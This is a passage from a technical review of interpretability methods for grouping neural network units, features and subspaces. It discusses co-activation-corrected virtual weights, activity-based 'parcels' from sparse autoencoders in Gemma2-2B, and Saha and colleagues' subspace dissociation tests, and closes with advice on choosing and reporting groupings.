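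This work also compares the geometry of features with their activity. Virtual weights measure geometry, since a virtual weight is large when the direction one item writes lines up with the direction another reads. For the outputs of "IN", the median virtual weight was about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness was about a ten-thousandth of the largest. Many directions therefore line up without affecting the predictions. Virtual weight was only weakly related to helpfulness, while the most helpful weights were among the most effective.

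Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million connections, about 17 times the number of weights in the original network. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would allow a sparser description.

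The correction also leaves some interference. A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had large weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list, but harmful weights remained mixed in with helpful ones.

The corrected graph can also miss inhibition. In the gating example of the previous sections, unit G keeps unit V silent through a weight of −10. Because V is never active when G is, both ERA and TWERA are zero for that connection. The corrected graph therefore omits it, although removing G would switch V on. The one-layer study partly addressed this by calculating, for some weights, what would have happened without them.

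An analyst can feed corrected weights into any of the graph-clustering methods described earlier. The groups would then depend on the text used for the correction, so this approach loses the main advantage of starting from the weights. It also combines wiring and activity into one number, which hides any differences between them, so the analyst has to compute the two groupings separately to see where they differ.

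### Groups of features in language models

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses both activity and wiring, but forms its groups from activity alone. It starts from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, each of the 26 layers has a dictionary of 16,384 features.

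Sun and colleagues recorded each feature's average activation in every sentence of the answers to a large collection of benchmark questions. They dropped features that were active in too few sentences (3% or fewer for Gemma) or that responded too broadly. They then shortened the list of activations for each remaining feature to a smaller set of coordinates z_j, and assigned the feature to the group p with the lowest cost:

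J(j, p) = 1 − cos(z_j, μ_p) + 0.01 × (average distance in layers between feature j and the members of p)

Here μ_p is the normalized average of the group's members. The first term of the cost groups features that are activated by the same sentences, so this is a response-based grouping. The layer term mildly favors features from nearby layers. A distance of ten layers has the same effect on the cost as a drop of 0.1 in the cosine.

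The method produced 270 groups, which Sun and colleagues call parcels. They chose that number by scoring options from 10 to 300. Clustering quality made up 40% of the score. The other 60% came from a language model's ratings of how specific, accurate and distinct the written descriptions of the groups were. The choice of 270 therefore depends partly on how easy the groups were to describe.

Sun and colleagues also calculate a "structural connectome" of the parcels. The connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later layer is the cosine between the direction that the earlier feature writes and the direction that the later one reads. They average these cosines over all such pairs between two parcels. They do this after forming the groups, so the connectome doesn't test whether grouping by wiring would have produced the same parcels. It also isn't corrected for co-activation,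 so the problem of interference weights applies to it.

Interventions provide some evidence that the parcels matter. Sun and colleagues linked parcels to capabilities, such as language understanding, and found that suppressing a strongly linked parcel lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing an unrelated one. But they chose the links partly by the effect of steering a parcel, so the selection may explain part of the later result.

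### Grouping directions instead of units

Saha and colleagues make the strongest case against units as the things to be grouped. They look for a matrix Q that turns the activations h into new coordinates:

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first block of coordinates should carry task A, the second task B, and the last everything else. Limiting Q in different ways gives three versions of the question. If Q is a permutation, it only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units. If Q is orthogonal, it can rotate the activation space but not stretch it. If Q is any invertible matrix, it can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit on its condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest). Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each version allows everything the stricter ones do.

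A two-unit example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a network must carry two independent quantities, a for task A and b for task B.

| Activations of the two units | Can units separate the tasks? | Can a rotation? | Can an invertible matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | yes | yes |
| a + b, a − b | no | yes | yes |
| a + b, b | no | no | yes |

In the second row, rotating by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to a and another proportional to b. In the third row, the network recovers a by subtracting the second unit from the first. Removing the first unit harms only task A, but removing the second harms both tasks. No rotation fully separates a and b, because the directions that carry them are not perpendicular. The invertible change of coordinates z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂ does separate them.

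To find Q in recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained it together with simple readouts, so that each block alone contained enough information for its own task. They then ran the original network on 500 new trials per task and set one block to zero at every time step, converting back to the network's own coordinates each time. The double dissociation index (DDI) summarizes the damage:

DDI = max(min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(Δ′_A, Δ′_B), 0)

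Δ_A is the fall in accuracy on task A when the block for A is removed, and Δ′_A is the fall on task A when the block for B is removed. Δ_B and Δ′_B are defined the same way for task B, with the blocks swapped. The index is the smaller of the two intended effects (Δ_A and Δ_B) minus the larger of the two side effects (Δ′_A and Δ′_B).

In the motion and colour networks, for instance, accuracy on both tasks was 87.2% before either block was removed. Removing the motion block lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour block lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended effects are drops of 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are drops of 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28.

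The next table gives the index for these networks and for the networks trained on eleven tasks. For the eleven-task networks, the two tasks were responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

| Parts made of | Eleven tasks, softplus | Eleven tasks, tanh | Motion and colour, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
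| Units, best permutation found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 | – |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| Invertible (linear) subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Softplus networks form clear clusters by task variance and also separate the tasks at every level. Tanh networks separate the tasks only after a change of coordinates, and the motion and colour networks need a change that is not a rotation.

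The index's maximum depends on the task, so its scores need a reference point. In the motion and colour task, guessing gives 50% accuracy and the intact networks reach about 87%, so a block whose removal reduces a network to guessing scores at most 0.37. The score of 0.28 is about three quarters of that. In the eleven-task networks, a response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, which a random direction does one time in five, so the maximum is about 0.75 to 0.8. Relative to that maximum, 0.73 is nearly complete separation, and 0.47 is substantial but partial.

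### Could the search create the separation?

A method that uses task labels to search for separate subspaces might produce them in any network, especially when it can stretch the space. Saha and colleagues tested this in several ways.

Some pairs of tasks should not separate. In one pair, both tasks require comparing two stimuli, but one presents them simultaneously and the other puts a delay between them, which also requires memory. In another pair, both tasks require the same comparison, but only one requires ignoring a second sense. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for such pairs was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

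In the motion and colour networks, they also replaced the learned matrix with random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts, and repeated the search after shuffling the targets.

| Matrix | Average index over ten networks |
|---|---|
| Learned with the true targets | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned with shuffled targets | 0.010 |

No random or shuffled version reached the index of the learned matrix for the same network, so flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the result.

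The search for separating subspaces in the eleven-task networks began from units ranked by task variance, and every 100 rounds it saved the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy. Both choices favour separation, although the final test used new trials. The result shows that a separating pair of subspaces exists, but another search might find a different pair that separates the tasks equally well. Each search also covers only two chosen tasks. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and the subspaces for one pair may not fit those for another. The method can therefore show that two functions are separable, but it does not divide the network into a list of parts.

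The comparison with units also has a gap, because neither unit grouping started from ablation profiles. The first ranked units by their responses, and the second trained a permutation so that each set of units could support its task. A better unit grouping than the one that scored 0.08 might therefore exist in the tanh networks.

Lange and colleagues argue that looking for subspaces with dissimilar activity often reduces to clustering single units. The tanh results are some reason for caution about this shortcut, though they measure damage from removal rather than similarity of activity.

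### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues removed subspaces and measured performance (ablation) only in recurrent networks. Their results on vision and language models come from retrieval, a search for an input's nearest neighbours within each subspace, and they list removal tests as a next step. Their abstract nevertheless describes content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, as separating under ablation.

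For vision, they trained Q on images that shared either a scene or an artistic style. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They took its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and compared how often those neighbours shared its style or content. A ratio of 1 means the two subspaces did equally well. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

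| Matrix | Style: style subspace against content subspace | Content: content subspace against style subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image networks also separated best with an invertible matrix. The exceptions were the ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, whose ratios stayed close to 1. Shuffling the labels brought the ratios for Swin-Base back to about 1, so the division found there was not an artifact of the method.

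In GPT-2 XL, a language model, the syntactic subspace's advantage at finding sentences with the same grammatical template was 0.00 for permutations, 0.85 for orthogonal matrices and 0.95 for invertible matrices. This advantage is the difference between the two subspaces' success rates, divided by the syntactic subspace's rate. The other subspace's advantage at finding paraphrases was 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79, respectively.

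These results show that the information is separable, as the regression did for motion and colour. But removing the motion and colour directions hardly changed behaviour, so retrieval cannot show whether a model could still recognize objects without its style subspace. Style subspaces also better predict activity in early visual areas of the brain, and content subspaces better predict it in higher ones, but this finding has the same limit.

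### Choosing a grouping

The table matches common questions to a starting point.

| Question | Grouping to start from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What will removing or changing a part do? | Effect-based | Other parts take over, or the test inputs leave out a case |
| What information does the network represent? | Response-based | The network may not use the information |
| Which parts deserve a closer look, without data? | Wiring-based | Large weights that never matter |
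| Can one part ever influence another? | The paths between them | Only a missing path settles the question |

An analyst planning an intervention should measure effects using the same kind of change. For example, someone who intends to set units to their average activation should not choose them from profiles obtained by setting units to zero. It is also worth measuring effects on each task or output separately, and removing the whole group as well as single units.

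If testing every unit or set takes too much compute, the analyst can use a grouping that takes less to choose candidates for ablation, as Yang and colleagues did with task-variance clusters. If ablating unit groups does not produce a double dissociation, the analyst should try rotated or linear subspaces before concluding that the network does not separate the tasks.

Correlations or task variances are appropriate grouping criteria for describing a representation. When most units respond to mixtures of features, it is better to group features or subspaces than units. The description should specify which inputs it covers.

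To screen units without data, the analyst should normalize the weights, then cluster units by their incoming weights as a guide to what they respond to, or by their outgoing weights as a guide to what they affect. In a language model, weights between features are easier to interpret than weights between units, but the analyst should check the largest ones against activity as soon as some text is available.

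### What to report

A reader can judge how robust a grouping is only if the analyst reports enough to repeat it and to see how it could have failed:

- **Elements and scaling.** Whether the groups contain units, features or subspaces, and how the analyst normalized weights or activations.
- **Inputs.** Which data the similarities come from. Lange and colleagues calculated theirs on images held out from training, which keeps memorized examples from shaping the groups.
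- **Stability.** How well the method agrees with itself across random starts and halves of the data, next to its agreement with any other grouping and the score expected by chance.
- **Alternatives.** Results for more than one similarity measure and more than one number of groups. Lange and colleagues also tried several scores for comparing partitions and found the same pattern with each.
- **References.** Results for untrained networks, shuffled weights or shuffled labels, depending on what the method uses.
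- **Removal.** The replacement value, the damage to tasks that should have been spared, and the damage from random groups of the same size. Accuracy before removal and accuracy from guessing belong here too, since an index of 0.28 can be most of what a task allows.
- **Failures.** Every pair of tasks or number of groups tried, including those that did not separate. The pairs that failed in the recurrent networks are among the best reasons to believe the ones that succeeded.
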